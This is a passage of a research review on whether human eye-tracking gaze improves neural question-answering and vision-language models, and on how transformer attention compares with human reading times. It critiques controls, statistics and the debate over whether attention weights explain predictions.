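*L_QA* is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. For *L_gaze*, the network multiplies each word's vector after the last layer by a learned vector, which gives one number per word, and softmax turns these numbers into predicted shares. The network does this once for each of the four answer options and averages the results. With *hⱼ* as the readers' mean gaze share and *pⱼ* as the predicted share,

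*L_gaze = −Σⱼ hⱼ log pⱼ*

This equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so lowering one lowers the other.

Suppose *α* is 0.2, the text is the museum sentence, and the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60. If it predicts Model B's shares, the loss is 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 1.55 = 0.72. If it predicts Model C's more lopsided shares, *L_gaze* rises to 1.92, and the network must give the correct answer a probability of 0.66 to keep the total loss at 0.72.

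Malmaud and colleagues train the network to reproduce human gaze as an output, without constraining its attention weights. It can do this with any attention pattern, as long as its word vectors encode how long people look at each word. A gain in accuracy would therefore show that gaze data contain something useful for answering questions, but not that human-like attention weights help.

The researchers trained on 18 of the 30 articles, chose *α* and the length of training on six more, and tested on the last six, rotating the articles until they had tested all of them. They also replaced the gaze of people who knew the question with other targets. These are the accuracies of RoBERTa Large on the OneStop questions, averaged over three runs:

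| What the network predicts besides the answer | Without earlier RACE training | After RACE training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.9% | 85.9% |
| Similarity of each word to the question | 78.9% | 87.3% |
| Gaze on unrelated newspaper articles | 78.2% | 86.6% |
| Gaze of readers who had not seen the question | 80.2% | 87.0% |
| Annotated critical span | 80.7% | 86.5% |
| Gaze of readers who had seen the question | 80.5% | 88.0% |

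After RACE training, question-driven gaze gave the best result, 2.1 points above the network with no second task. But the similarity scores, which require no eye tracker, account for 1.4 of those points. The remaining 0.7 correspond to about seven of the 972 question-paragraph pairs. Malmaud and colleagues report that the gains over the strongest alternatives were not statistically significant.

Without RACE training, every second task raised accuracy by at least 15 points, even gaze on unrelated articles, which contains no information about the OneStop paragraphs or questions. Most of this gain must therefore come from having a second task, or from the way the researchers tuned the networks. Each network with a second task was the best of several attempts with different values of *α*, while the plain network had only one value. Large networks sometimes fail to learn from as few as 580 training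 examples. If failed runs stayed at 25% and successful ones reached 80%, a failure rate of about 31% would produce the plain network's average of 62.9%. Extra attempts would mostly avoid such failures, whatever the second task was.

The comparison between the two groups of OneStop readers is more informative, because the texts, the loss and the tuning are the same. Training on gaze from people who knew the question gave accuracy 0.3 to 2.4 points higher for both sizes of RoBERTa, with and without RACE training. The four comparisons aren't independent, because they use the same questions and readers, but they suggest a small benefit from the way knowing the question changes gaze.

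The benefit hardly carried over to other questions. Among the networks trained and tested on RACE, training on question-driven gaze raised RoBERTa Large's accuracy from 82.9% to 83.0%.

### Adding gaze to the attention scores

Zhang and Hollenstein (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Features Masking Transformer Attention in Question-Answering Tasks*, changed the attention weights directly. They added a number based on each word's looking time to the attention scores before softmax:

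*Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V*

*M* is called a mask, but it adjusts the attention scores without hiding anything. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 normally give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the mask adds 1 to the third score, the weights become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

The researchers built three masks from first fixation duration and three from total fixation duration. The standard mask contains the standardised durations. The "weakened" mask contains *exp(x − 1)* for each standardised duration *x*, and the "augmented" mask contains the softmax of *x*. As described, the last two differ only in scale, because dividing *exp(x − 1)* by its sum over the text gives the softmax of *x*. For a text of 300 tokens, the values in the "weakened" mask would be at least 110 times as large as those in the "augmented" one, unless the researchers rescaled them afterwards. This makes it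 hard to accept their conclusion that BERT benefits from weakened gaze data and ALBERT from augmented data.

The masks also had to be very small. In a pilot with ALBERT, accuracy was 2.4% with a full-scale mask and 81.3% at the best of the smaller scales, about a thousandth or less of the original size. If the scale is a simple multiplier, a mask value of 1 would then change a weight of 0.0900 to about 0.0901. Accuracy fell to 74.9% with a mask ten times smaller, though the further reduction should have made almost no difference. Chance variation between training runs is therefore probably several percentage points.

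For real gaze, Zhang and Hollenstein combined four collections of gaze data recorded during ordinary reading and used a program to generate 2,051 questions about the texts. The readers never saw these questions, so the questions could not have influenced their gaze. For predicted gaze, they used SQuAD, a standard set of questions whose answers are stretches of the passage, and a model that estimates looking times from simple word properties. The table compares their networks without a mask to those with each of the six masks, with each result averaged over five runs.

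| Network and gaze | No mask | Best mask | Average of the six masks | Masks better than none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, real | 81.6% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 3 |
| BERT, real | 77.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% | 3 |
| ALBERT, predicted | 82.1% | 82.5% | 81.7% | 2 |
| BERT, predicted | 79.7% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 1 |

Zhang and Hollenstein conclude that gaze improves performance but makes it less stable. Their averages don't show an improvement, since masks did slightly worse on average than no mask in all four cases. Picking the best of six masks favours the masks. With the variation they report for ALBERT and real gaze, the best of six masks with no real effect would beat the average mask by about 0.9 points. The best mask's observed gain over no mask is only a little larger, at 1.3 points, or about five of some 410 test questions.

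They also conclude that real gaze helps more than predicted gaze, but they tested the two on different questions, with very different amounts of training data. Predicting gaze for the texts in the first experiment would have allowed a fair comparison.

Researchers have since used predicted gaze in reward models, which learn which of two chatbot responses people prefer. In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models based on Llama 3 a predicted total fixation duration for every token. They then spread each token's time over its neighbours, because readers also take in text around the word they fixate. This raised one model's accuracy from 69.2% to 74.8%. Both versions used predicted gaze, so the gain shows only that spreading the times worked better than not spreading them. Accuracy without spreading also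 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points over six runs.

### When random maps work as well as human ones

Work on questions about images shows why it isn't enough to compare against a network trained without human attention data. *Taking a HINT* (2019) introduced a method that trains a network to be most sensitive to the parts of an image that people consider important, using the sharpening maps from Das and colleagues. With maps for only 1.5% of the training data, accuracy rose by 5 points on VQA-CP. The common answers in VQA-CP differ between training and test questions, so a network that has learned to answer "tennis" to most questions about sport does badly.

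In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with random maps and with inverted human maps, so that in the inverted case the network learned to rely on irrelevant regions. The last column of the table gives accuracy on the ordinary version of the test, where the common answers stay the same.

| Regions the network learned to rely on | Common answers changed | Common answers unchanged |
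|---|---|---|
| No such training | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Random | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| None, but a penalty on every answer | 48.9% | 62.6% |

Human maps raised accuracy by 8.1 points on the changed test and random maps by 8.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers explain the gain as regularisation, meaning that the extra objective stops the network from fitting its training examples too closely. As expected from regularisation, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with human maps. The method in the last row uses no maps and instead pushes the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data. It did slightly better than any of the maps.

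When the answers were unchanged, human maps lowered accuracy by 1.8 points less than random maps did, which might be due to the content of the human maps. But human maps had no such advantage in a related method that Shrestha and colleagues also tested.

The content of human importance maps can matter under other conditions. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) also trained a network to answer from the important regions alone and to be unsure when it saw only the unimportant ones. Accuracy rose with human maps but not with random ones. Early experiments had suggested that training attention weights directly was ineffective, so they dropped that approach.

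*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) identifies one reason why such training may fail. The networks receive a list of objects found by a detection program, and they can't learn to attend to objects the program missed. The list contained everything needed for the answer for only 30% of the training questions.

When Reich and Schultz trained attention towards the relevant objects in the usual way, accuracy fell from 55.9% to 55.3% on test questions with changed answers and complete object lists. After they added the missing objects to the training data, the same method raised accuracy from 62.5% to 66.2%. When they chose objects by location alone, they marked about twice as many, including many irrelevant ones, and the gain was only 1.5 points. More accurate targets therefore helped more, which a general regularising effect doesn't explain.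 However, these targets came from annotated objects, not from human gaze.

To find out whether the content of gaze helps, researchers need to replace it with something else and keep the rest of the training and tuning the same. Different substitutes answer different questions:

| Substitute for real gaze | What it means if real gaze does better | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | The gain is more than an effect of the extra objective | Shrestha and colleagues |
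| Gaze from another example | The gaze has to belong to the text or image in question | Sarch and colleagues |
| Gaze on the same text without the question | The question's effect on gaze is useful | Malmaud and colleagues |
| Annotated evidence | Gaze contains more than the location of the evidence | Malmaud and colleagues |

Zhang and Hollenstein used none of these. Comparison with a network that has no mask shows whether the whole procedure helps, but not whether the looking times contributed to any improvement.

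### Pulling attention towards gaze on charts

For *ChartGaze*, Salamatian and colleagues trained the attention weights of vision-language models to match the gaze maps they had recorded. They averaged each model's early-layer attention over heads, layers and words to get one map, and added its distance from the gaze map to the usual loss:

*L = L_answer + (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ(gᵢ − aᵢ)²*, with *wᵢ = 1/(1.1 − gᵢ)*

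Here *gᵢ* is the human gaze at point *i*, *aᵢ* is the model's attention there, and *N* is the number of points. If *g* ranges from 0 to 1, an error at the most-viewed point counts about eleven times as much as the same error at a point nobody viewed.

| Model | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, answers and gaze | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA, 450 million parameters | 62.6% | 63.8% | −0.05 → 0.39 |
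| InternVL2, 4 billion | 63.9% | 65.5% | −0.03 → 0.40 |
| InternVL2, 8 billion | 65.4% | 67.9% | −0.02 → 0.42 |
| ChartGemma, 3 billion | 72.5% | 72.7% | 0.09 → 0.44 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the largest, 2.56 points, corresponds to about 24 of the 922 held-out questions. ChartGemma's attention moved towards human gaze by a similar amount, but its accuracy barely changed. Its developers had already trained it on more than 120,000 charts, so it may have had less to gain. With only a quarter of the training data, the gain for the larger InternVL2 model rose to 3.9 points. This could be because gaze supplies missing information, or because it acts as a regulariser, since overfitting is worse with little data.

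Closer agreement with gaze didn't always mean better answers. When Salamatian and colleagues blurred the gaze maps more heavily, TinyLLaVA's correlation with them rose from 0.39 to 0.49, but its accuracy fell to 61.5%, below the 62.6% it reached when trained without gaze. Three other formulas for the distance between the maps also produced clearly positive correlations with gaze, but accuracies between 60.4% and 62.4%, again lower than without gaze. The benefit therefore depends on the amount of blur and the distance formula, which the researchers had to find by trial.

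The researchers covered the regions people had looked at to test whether the larger InternVL2 model used them. Accuracy fell by 8.0 points in the gaze-trained version and 5.2 in the other. The researchers take this as evidence that gaze training made the model rely more on those regions. But covering the rest of the chart also hurt the gaze-trained version more, by 4.2 points against 2.5. Some of the larger drop may reflect its higher starting accuracy. Training the models on charts paired with gaze maps from other charts would test more directly whether it matters where people looked.

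### Shuffling the gaze traces

Sarch and colleagues did include such a test in their November 2026 study. They gave a large model an image, a question and the list of points where a person had looked (fixations), and asked it to write reasoning that names locations in the image. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on this reasoning. The trained model receives only the image and the question. In the strictest version, the large model had to write a reasoning step for every fixation. In a looser version, called GGR, it could ignore fixations and add other locations. For the shuffled control, they gave the large model fixations from a different example.

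| Training data | Accuracy | Gaze alignment (bits per fixation) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.5% | 0.46 |
| Reasoning written without gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| A step for every fixation, shuffled | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| GGR | 65.3% | 0.84 |
| GGR, shuffled | 63.4% | 0.68 |

When the reasoning had a step for every fixation, shuffling removed the alignment with human gaze but left accuracy almost unchanged. The model had learned to name the places where people look, but this did not improve its answers. However, this version was a poor way to use gaze, since it scored 8.3 points lower than training without gaze. According to Sarch and colleagues, the model kept re-examining the same places and got caught in loops. The large model also wrote this reasoning in three stages instead of one, so gaze may not explain the whole deficit.

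The content of gaze has a better chance to help in GGR. Correct fixations raised accuracy there by 1.1 points compared with no gaze, while shuffled fixations lowered it by 0.8, a difference of 1.9 points. Human gaze therefore contained some information that helped the model answer, beyond any regularising effect. Alignment stayed fairly high after shuffling because the large model was instructed to rely on the image whenever the fixations conflicted with it.

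The GGR model lost its accuracy advantage after reinforcement learning without gaze data, when it matched the model trained without gaze at 68.8%. GGR still had higher gaze alignment, at 1.15 bits against 0.99. In 74.9% of its sampled steps, compared with 70.5% for the other model, it made claims that the image supported while pointing at or near the right place. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the steps, and two people who checked 100 of its judgements agreed with 86% and 84% of them.

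## Why the studies reach different answers

Published correlations between transformer attention and human reading times range from about −0.1 to 0.75. The studies differ in many ways, so a gap between two of their results is hard to trace to a single cause.

| Study | Task and readers | Question seen | Model | Word score | Measure of agreement | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
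| Hahn and Keller | Missing name in a news text; 10 per group | Before or after | NEAT (recurrent) | Learned chance of fixating the word | Regression coefficient | Other predictors | Better prediction of first-pass time |
| Sood and colleagues | Film plots; 5–6 native readers per text | With the text | LSTM, CNN, fine-tuned XLNet | Word stage; for XLNet, maximum in the last layer | KL divergence | None | About 0.02 for all, LSTM slightly closer than XLNet |
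| Bensemann and colleagues | Six collections, mostly ordinary reading | Varies | 31 pretrained transformers | First layer, mean | Spearman, words pooled | One-word sentences removed | 0.75 for one model and one novel |
| Brandl and colleagues | Relation search; 12 native readers | Before | Pretrained BERT | Last layer, mean; attention flow | Spearman within sentences | Word rarity and E-Z Reader, for comparison | 0.09 (last layer); 0.61 (flow) |
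| Wu and colleagues | Same recordings | Before | Seven fine-tuned models | Gradient saliency | Spearman within sentences | Untrained networks | 0.42 to 0.53 |
| Mouratidi and Poesio | Same recordings | Before | Pretrained BERT and Llama 3.1 | Best layer; flow; saliency | Spearman | Length, frequency, surprisal, word type | BERT 0.53 to 0.62; Llama 0.05 to about 0.4 |
| Zou and colleagues | Exam passages; 25 second-language readers per question | Before | Fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa | 144 weights, fitted to reading times | Pearson on held-out passages | Length, frequency, surprisal, layout, relevance | About 0.5; 0.2 after all controls |

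### Three measures, three scales

The results in the last column can't be ranked against each other because they use different measures. Suppose people's gaze shares for four words are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and an attention head gives the same words 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The Spearman correlation is −1, the lowest possible. A regression can give the head a negative coefficient and predict the gaze perfectly, for a score of 1. The KL divergence is 0.46 nats, which is worse than the 0.11 for equal weights. The 0.5 from the exam passages therefore doesn't show slightly weaker agreement than the 0.61 from the relation search.

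Part of the conflict comes from a misreading of the film-plot study. Bensemann and colleagues mistook XLNet's result for a correlation between attention and gaze, and Mouratidi and Poesio repeat the mistake. Zou and colleagues likewise describe the study as finding no meaningful correlation between transformer attention and reading time. Researchers have therefore tried to explain the absence of a correlation that nobody had measured. They still need to explain why XLNet diverged from gaze somewhat more than the LSTM did, and why the last layer matches readers poorly in some data and apparently well in others.

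### First layer or last layer

Wu and colleagues attribute the mixed findings to how researchers extracted the attention weights. The film-plot study used maximum values from the last layer, whereas Bensemann and colleagues averaged the values in the first. Bensemann and colleagues examined every layer because the film-plot study had reported only one, and they found that the first layer generally matched gaze best. Their six collections of gaze recordings included those from the film-plot study, and their 31 models included XLNet. But they also split the plots into sentences, measured correlation instead of KL divergence, and did not fine-tune the models. Any of these changes could have contributed to the different results.

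Brandl and colleagues changed only the word score, so their comparison is cleaner. The resulting gap, from 0.09 to 0.61, is as large as most of the disagreements in the table.

The layer probably matters more than the use of a maximum. Mouratidi and Poesio gave each word the maximum score among its pieces, citing the film-plot study as their model, and BERT's first layer still reached 0.56 on relation search and 0.69 in normal reading. However, the film-plot study took a different maximum, over a token's whole list of weights, and nobody seems to have tried that on an early layer.

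The choice of layer alone can't explain why the results differ. Zou and colleagues report that Bolotova and colleagues, in a study of judging answers, found that last-layer attention correlated with reading time better than basic measures of word frequency did. In the relation search, BERT's last layer did far worse than word rarity (0.09 against 0.46). Something else must differ between the two cases, such as fine-tuning, the task, or how the researchers combined the weights.

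### Relevance and native readers

Zou and colleagues offer a different explanation. Fine-tuning makes the last layer sensitive to words relevant to the task, but relevance has only a weak effect on how long native readers look at a word. The correlation between last-layer attention and reading time may therefore appear in one experiment and not in another. Shallower layers respond to basic properties of the text, which affect all readers reliably.

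This fits the film-plot study, which used native readers and a fine-tuned network. It also predicts that a fine-tuned last layer will match people better when they are reading for the task, as it did for the small set of repeated sentences in Brandl and colleagues' data. Finally, it predicts that last layers will match second-language readers better than native ones. Zou and colleagues have the recordings to test this, but they report how well all 144 weights together predict reading times in each group, not how well the last layer does.

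The explanation doesn't account for BERT's low correlation with gaze before fine-tuning. Its last layer had not yet learned which words matter for finding a relation, but its attention still correlated with gaze at only 0.09. That attention was more concentrated than the readers' gaze, so nearly uniform weights can't be the reason. It fell mostly on different words from those people looked at longest.

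The two explanations are compatible. Early layers may match gaze better in general, while the match in late layers depends on whether the network has learned the task and on how strongly the task affects the readers.

### Other candidates

**Text length.** Agreement may be lower over a whole passage than within a sentence. In an experiment by Sen and colleagues, cited by Bensemann and colleagues, people highlighted the words that mattered for judging Yelp reviews. These words matched a recurrent network's attention less closely as the reviews got longer. In the data of Brandl and colleagues, by contrast, correlations were fairly stable across sentence lengths, except for some fluctuation among short sentences. But even long sentences are short compared with a film plot, so this is weak evidence about passages. The exam passages had up to 456 words and still gave a correlation of about 0.5,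 but with coefficients fitted to human data.

**Number of readers.** The film-plot averages come from only five or six people per text. The results of Wu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this matters. If readers vary independently around a common pattern, a model's correlation with the average of *n* readers is

*rₙ = r₁ √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))*

where *r₁* is its average correlation with single readers and *ρ* is the correlation between two readers. For BERT on relation search, *r₁* was 0.34, and the correlation with the average of 11 readers was 0.53, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.35. Five readers would then give 0.49, and 25 would give 0.55. The number of readers thus matters a great deal between one and five, but hardly accounts for differences between the studies in the table.

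**Word length and position.** Adding up the weights of a word's pieces favours long words, but Brandl and colleagues, like Mouratidi and Poesio, took the maximum instead and still found correlations around 0.6 with attention flow. BERT's attention also tends to be higher on long words for other reasons. This may be part of why early layers match gaze so well, since early-layer attention and reading time both depend strongly on properties such as word length. These properties can't be the whole reason, because attention improved predictions of gaze even after accounting for them in both studies that tested this. Only Zou and colleagues also controlled for position in the text.

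**Type of question.** Zou and colleagues suggest that different models might explain different reading tasks: a network trained to predict words for reading without a question, a recurrent network for finding an answer by matching words, and a transformer for reading that requires inference. This would reconcile their results with those of Hahn and Keller, whose recurrent network, NEAT, helped to predict how people read news articles. But nobody has tested a transformer on Hahn and Keller's recordings or NEAT on Zou and colleagues' exam passages.

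### Does fine-tuning bring attention closer to gaze?

The studies also seem to disagree about fine-tuning, and this conflict has a fairly simple explanation.

| Word score | Text | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 144 fitted weights (Zou and colleagues) | Exam passages, local questions | Better prediction |
| 144 fitted weights | Exam passages, global questions | No significant change |
| Gradient saliency (Wu and colleagues) | Film reviews and relation search | Higher in 12 of 14 comparisons |
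| Attention flow (Brandl and colleagues) | Film reviews and relation search | No significant change |
| Last layer, mean (Brandl and colleagues) | Relation search, 48 sentences | 0.12 → 0.23 |

Brandl and colleagues point to earlier evidence that fine-tuning changes a transformer's attention mainly in the later layers, which have little influence on attention flow. The 144 weights include those from the later layers, and the gradient passes through every layer on its way back to the input. If this explanation is right, fine-tuning has similar effects in all three studies, but attention flow doesn't reflect them.

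In the saliency results, fine-tuning raised the correlation more for decoders (0.07) than for encoders (0.02), averaged over both tasks. Some of the increase may come from training the new output layer rather than from any change in how the network processes the text.

The network's input matters too. The exam networks received the question along with the passage, so fine-tuning could teach them to attend to the parts of the passage relevant to that question. The relation-search networks received only the sentence.

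Zou and colleagues have published their recordings and code, so someone could separate the effect of the word score from that of the input by computing attention flow for their networks before and after fine-tuning. If flow didn't improve on local questions either, the word score would be the likely reason for the null result in the relation search. If it did improve, the missing question would be the better explanation.

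### Which patterns recur

In most comparisons of encoders with human gaze, the early layers match best. Bensemann and colleagues found this across many models and several collections of gaze data. Mouratidi and Poesio found it for BERT, although the correlation rose again somewhat after the middle layers. This pattern doesn't extend to decoders. Llama's first layer had almost no correlation with gaze in normal reading, and the decoders tested on chatbot answers also matched gaze better in later layers.

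Pretrained networks matched human reading attention more closely than untrained ones in both studies that compared them, even though the studies used different readers, texts and word scores. In the 14 comparisons by Wu and colleagues, pretraining raised the correlation by an average of 0.32, and fine-tuning added 0.04.

More accurate models aren't reliably more similar to readers, as XLNet's results on the film plots showed. Wu and colleagues found that BERT large and RoBERTa classified sentences more accurately than BERT base but matched gaze less well. Bensemann and colleagues found no relation between model size and the strength of the match.

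Other findings rest on a single study. Only the film-plot study found that an LSTM's attention was closer to gaze than a transformer's, and comparisons of local with global questions, or of native with second-language readers on the same questions, come only from Zou and colleagues. The low correlations for Llama's attention flow come from one model and one way of correcting for position. Agreement among the three relation-search studies is also weaker support than it seems, because they share the same 12 readers, and any peculiarity in how those people read would appear in all three.

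### A comparison that could separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare several models and word scores on the same readers, texts and questions. The OneStop materials that Malmaud and colleagues used are a good starting point because some questions about the same paragraph concern different parts of it.

Each participant would see the question before reading half of the paragraphs and after reading the other half, with the halves swapped between participants. This would remove differences between the two groups of readers. The study would need both native and second-language readers to test Zou and colleagues' explanation. The models would include BERT, XLNet, an LSTM and a recent decoder with published weights, each in untrained, pretrained and fine-tuned versions.

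The most useful control would be to give the network the wrong question. If people read a paragraph to answer question A, the network's attention should match their gaze better when the network is given question A than when it is given question B. Word length, frequency and position in the paragraph are the same in both cases, so they can't cause the difference.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
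|---|---|
| Choice of layer | Early layers beat late ones in every model, whether or not readers know the question |
| Relevance to the task | After fine-tuning, late layers match better when readers know the question, especially second-language readers |
| Text length | The match weakens when the same words are scored over the paragraph instead of the sentence |
| Word length and position | The match disappears after controls, and the wrong question does as well as the right one |

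The researchers would have to choose the word scores, controls and measure of agreement before seeing the results. BERT base has 12 layers, so three ways to combine a word's pieces and three measures of agreement already give 108 possible results for one model. *Through the Looking Glass* (Velichkovsky, Mukhin and colleagues, 2026), a review of eye tracking as a test of language models, similarly recommends checking whether conclusions survive other ways of matching words to tokens, and estimating how reliable the gaze data are. For studies of how people view scenes, it also proposes preregistered benchmarks with shared materials and processing steps, which would suit reading equally well.

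Such a study would need many readers, because the effect of the question is a difference between two noisy averages. In the relation-search data, average gaze in the two reading conditions correlated at 0.72. With the *ρ* of 0.35 estimated above, an average over 12 readers has a reliability of about 0.87, meaning that 13% of its variance is noise. The difference between two such averages has a reliability of (0.87 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72), or roughly 0.5, so about half of the apparent effect of the task is noise. Reducing that share to a fifth would take about 40 readers per condition. OneStop has ten readers for each question on the original version of a paragraph.

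Researchers could run a smaller test without new recordings, because the film-plot data are public. They could compute the divergence between gaze and XLNet's attention for the first and last layers, using both the mean and the maximum. If the first layer's attention were closer to the readers' gaze than the LSTM's is, the conclusion that XLNet resembles readers less than the LSTM does would depend on the choice of layer.

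## What a match between gaze and attention can show

Even if the comparison just described showed that BERT's first layer matched human gaze closely after every control, the meaning of the match would still be open to argument. Looking time is an imperfect measure of which words matter to a reader, and attention weights have the same problem as a measure of which words a network uses.

### Looking time as a measure of importance

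People look longer at words that are hard to process, whether or not those words matter for the question. Velichkovsky and colleagues point out that fixation times reflect word recognition, grammar, prediction and the revision of earlier interpretations all at once, and that no single measure isolates any one of them.

Important words can also be easy to read. Suppose the question is where a sample tested positive for Listeria, and the text contains "The Ohio sample did not test positive." A reader who misses "not" may answer "Ohio", but the word is short and common, and readers usually spend little time on it. Based on the OneStop estimate of 13 milliseconds per letter, they would spend about 65 milliseconds less on "not" than on "positive" because of length alone. Keith Rayner and Susan Duffy found something similar in their 1986 study, which also included the student and the steward. Readers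 did not look longer at verbs with a negative meaning than at matched verbs without one, although such a verb can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Readers also take in words before they fixate them, and sometimes without fixating them at all. In 1975 Rayner changed a word on the screen while the reader's eye was moving towards it. Readers looked at the new word for longer if it differed from the original, so they must have picked up something about the original before looking directly at it. A gaze share of zero therefore doesn't mean that a reader ignored the word.

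Processing can also continue after the eyes move to the next word. Rayner and Duffy found that the first fixation after a rare word was longer too, so some of the time a reader spends processing "steward" may be counted as time on "left".

Sometimes a long fixation has little to do with the text. In *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading* (2010), Erik Reichle, Andrew Reineberg and Jonathan Schooler found that when readers' minds wandered, their fixations were longer and depended less on the properties of the words than during normal reading. Mind-wandering is probably a smaller problem for the exam passages, where the bonus rewarded speed, than for the long ZuCo sessions.

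Averaging over many readers reduces the effect of mind-wandering, because people lose concentration at different places. It doesn't help with spillover or with words seen from a distance, which affect most readers in the same places.

### Do attention weights explain a network's answers?

The main dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began with recurrent networks that have one attention weight per word. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if these weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of word importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested this on text classification, inference between sentences, and question answering, including the CNN news questions that Hahn and Keller used to train NEAT.

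Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the CNN questions, tau was 0.20 between attention and gradients, and 0.16 between attention and the effect of deleting each word. With an encoder that processed every word separately, agreement with gradients rose to 0.48. The recurrent encoder is therefore a likely cause of the low agreement, since it mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector. Jain and Wallace concede that tau may also be low because the ranking of many irrelevant words is noisy.

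They then kept the trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". An automatic search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and produced almost the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed this prediction by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Different attention weights can produce the same score when the encoder has already spread the relevant information over the text. For example, if each of three word vectors would contribute −2 to the score when given all the weight, their total contribution is −2 for any set of weights that sums to 1.

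In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items from the attention stage of text classifiers and rescaled the remaining weights. In networks that attend to whole sentences, they compared removing the highest-weighted sentence with removing a random one. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. This is partly because a text can repeat the same information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

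They also removed items one at a time until the decision changed. In every network with an encoder that mixes in context, removing items in order of their gradients often changed the decision sooner than removing them in order of attention. Texts where the gradient order was faster outnumbered those where the attention order was faster by at least 1.6 to 1. In networks without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that mixing causes the problem.

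### The reply, and the special case of question answering

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

In their simplest test, Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed all attention weights at equal values and retrained the network. For telling baseball posts from hockey posts, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Changing the weights can hardly matter on a task like this, and they conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". For recognising diabetes from hospital notes, the score fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

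Another test moved the weights into a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights reflect how important the words are, they should help this network as well. The table gives its F1 scores on two of the four tasks.

| Where the weights came from | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own training | 0.699 | 0.888 |
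| A trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| An LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights worked best, so they contain information about the words that another network can use. The last row comes from networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy the first LSTM's predictions while attending to different words. Those alternative weights were much less useful in three of the four tasks, but just as useful in the fourth, which was to distinguish two types of anaemia. However, with a milder setting, one such network matched the original LSTM's accuracy on film reviews even though its attention was clearly different. This supports a weaker version of Jain and Wallace's claim, namely that accurate predictions don't require one particular pattern of attention.

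Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only binary classification, where a model can easily reach the same answer in different ways. They note that in Jain and Wallace's data, shuffling the attention weights considerably affected answers to the CNN questions. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) likewise reports that in question answering, unlike in several other tasks, removing items in order of attention quickly changed an ordinary LSTM's answer. This makes sense if only one sentence in an article names the state where the sample tested positive. Attention weights may therefore be more informative about answers to questions than the experiments on film reviews suggest, although their agreement with gradients on the CNN questions was low.

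Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to find out which input words mattered. A developer can instead use gradients or deletion, which take account of the whole path from input to answer. An attention weight describes only one point on that path. Wu and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to compare gaze with gradients. Bastings and Filippova still think it is worth studying what attention does within a network.

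Gradient methods can measure either sensitivity or saliency, which Bastings and Filippova distinguish. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if an input changed, and saliency is how much the input contributes to this particular output. If a score equals 5*x* and *x* is 0, the score is very sensitive to *x*, but *x* contributes nothing to it. The size of the gradient measures sensitivity, while multiplying the gradient by the input estimates saliency. By these definitions, Wu and colleagues compared gaze with the network's sensitivity. When words are deleted instead, the network may lose confidence only because a text with missing words is unlike its training data.

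### Vector size and mixing

Even within a single attention head, the weight is only half of the calculation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output for token *i* as

*yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)*

where *αᵢⱼ* is the attention weight and *f(xⱼ)* is the value vector of token *j* after the head's output transformation. They therefore measure a token's contribution by the length of *αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)*. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example: a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

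In BERT, the separator token between text segments often has a large weight and a short vector. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so they largely cancel out, which helps explain why changing the weight has so little effect.

Vector lengths also matter for comparisons with gaze. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from common to rare and found that rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. Without special tokens, full stops and commas, the figures were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT thus reduces the influence of common words mainly by giving them short vectors. Since people also spend less time on common words, the length of the weighted vector might match gaze better than the weight alone does. Zou and colleagues, Brandl and colleagues, and Mouratidi and Poesio all used the weights without the lengths.

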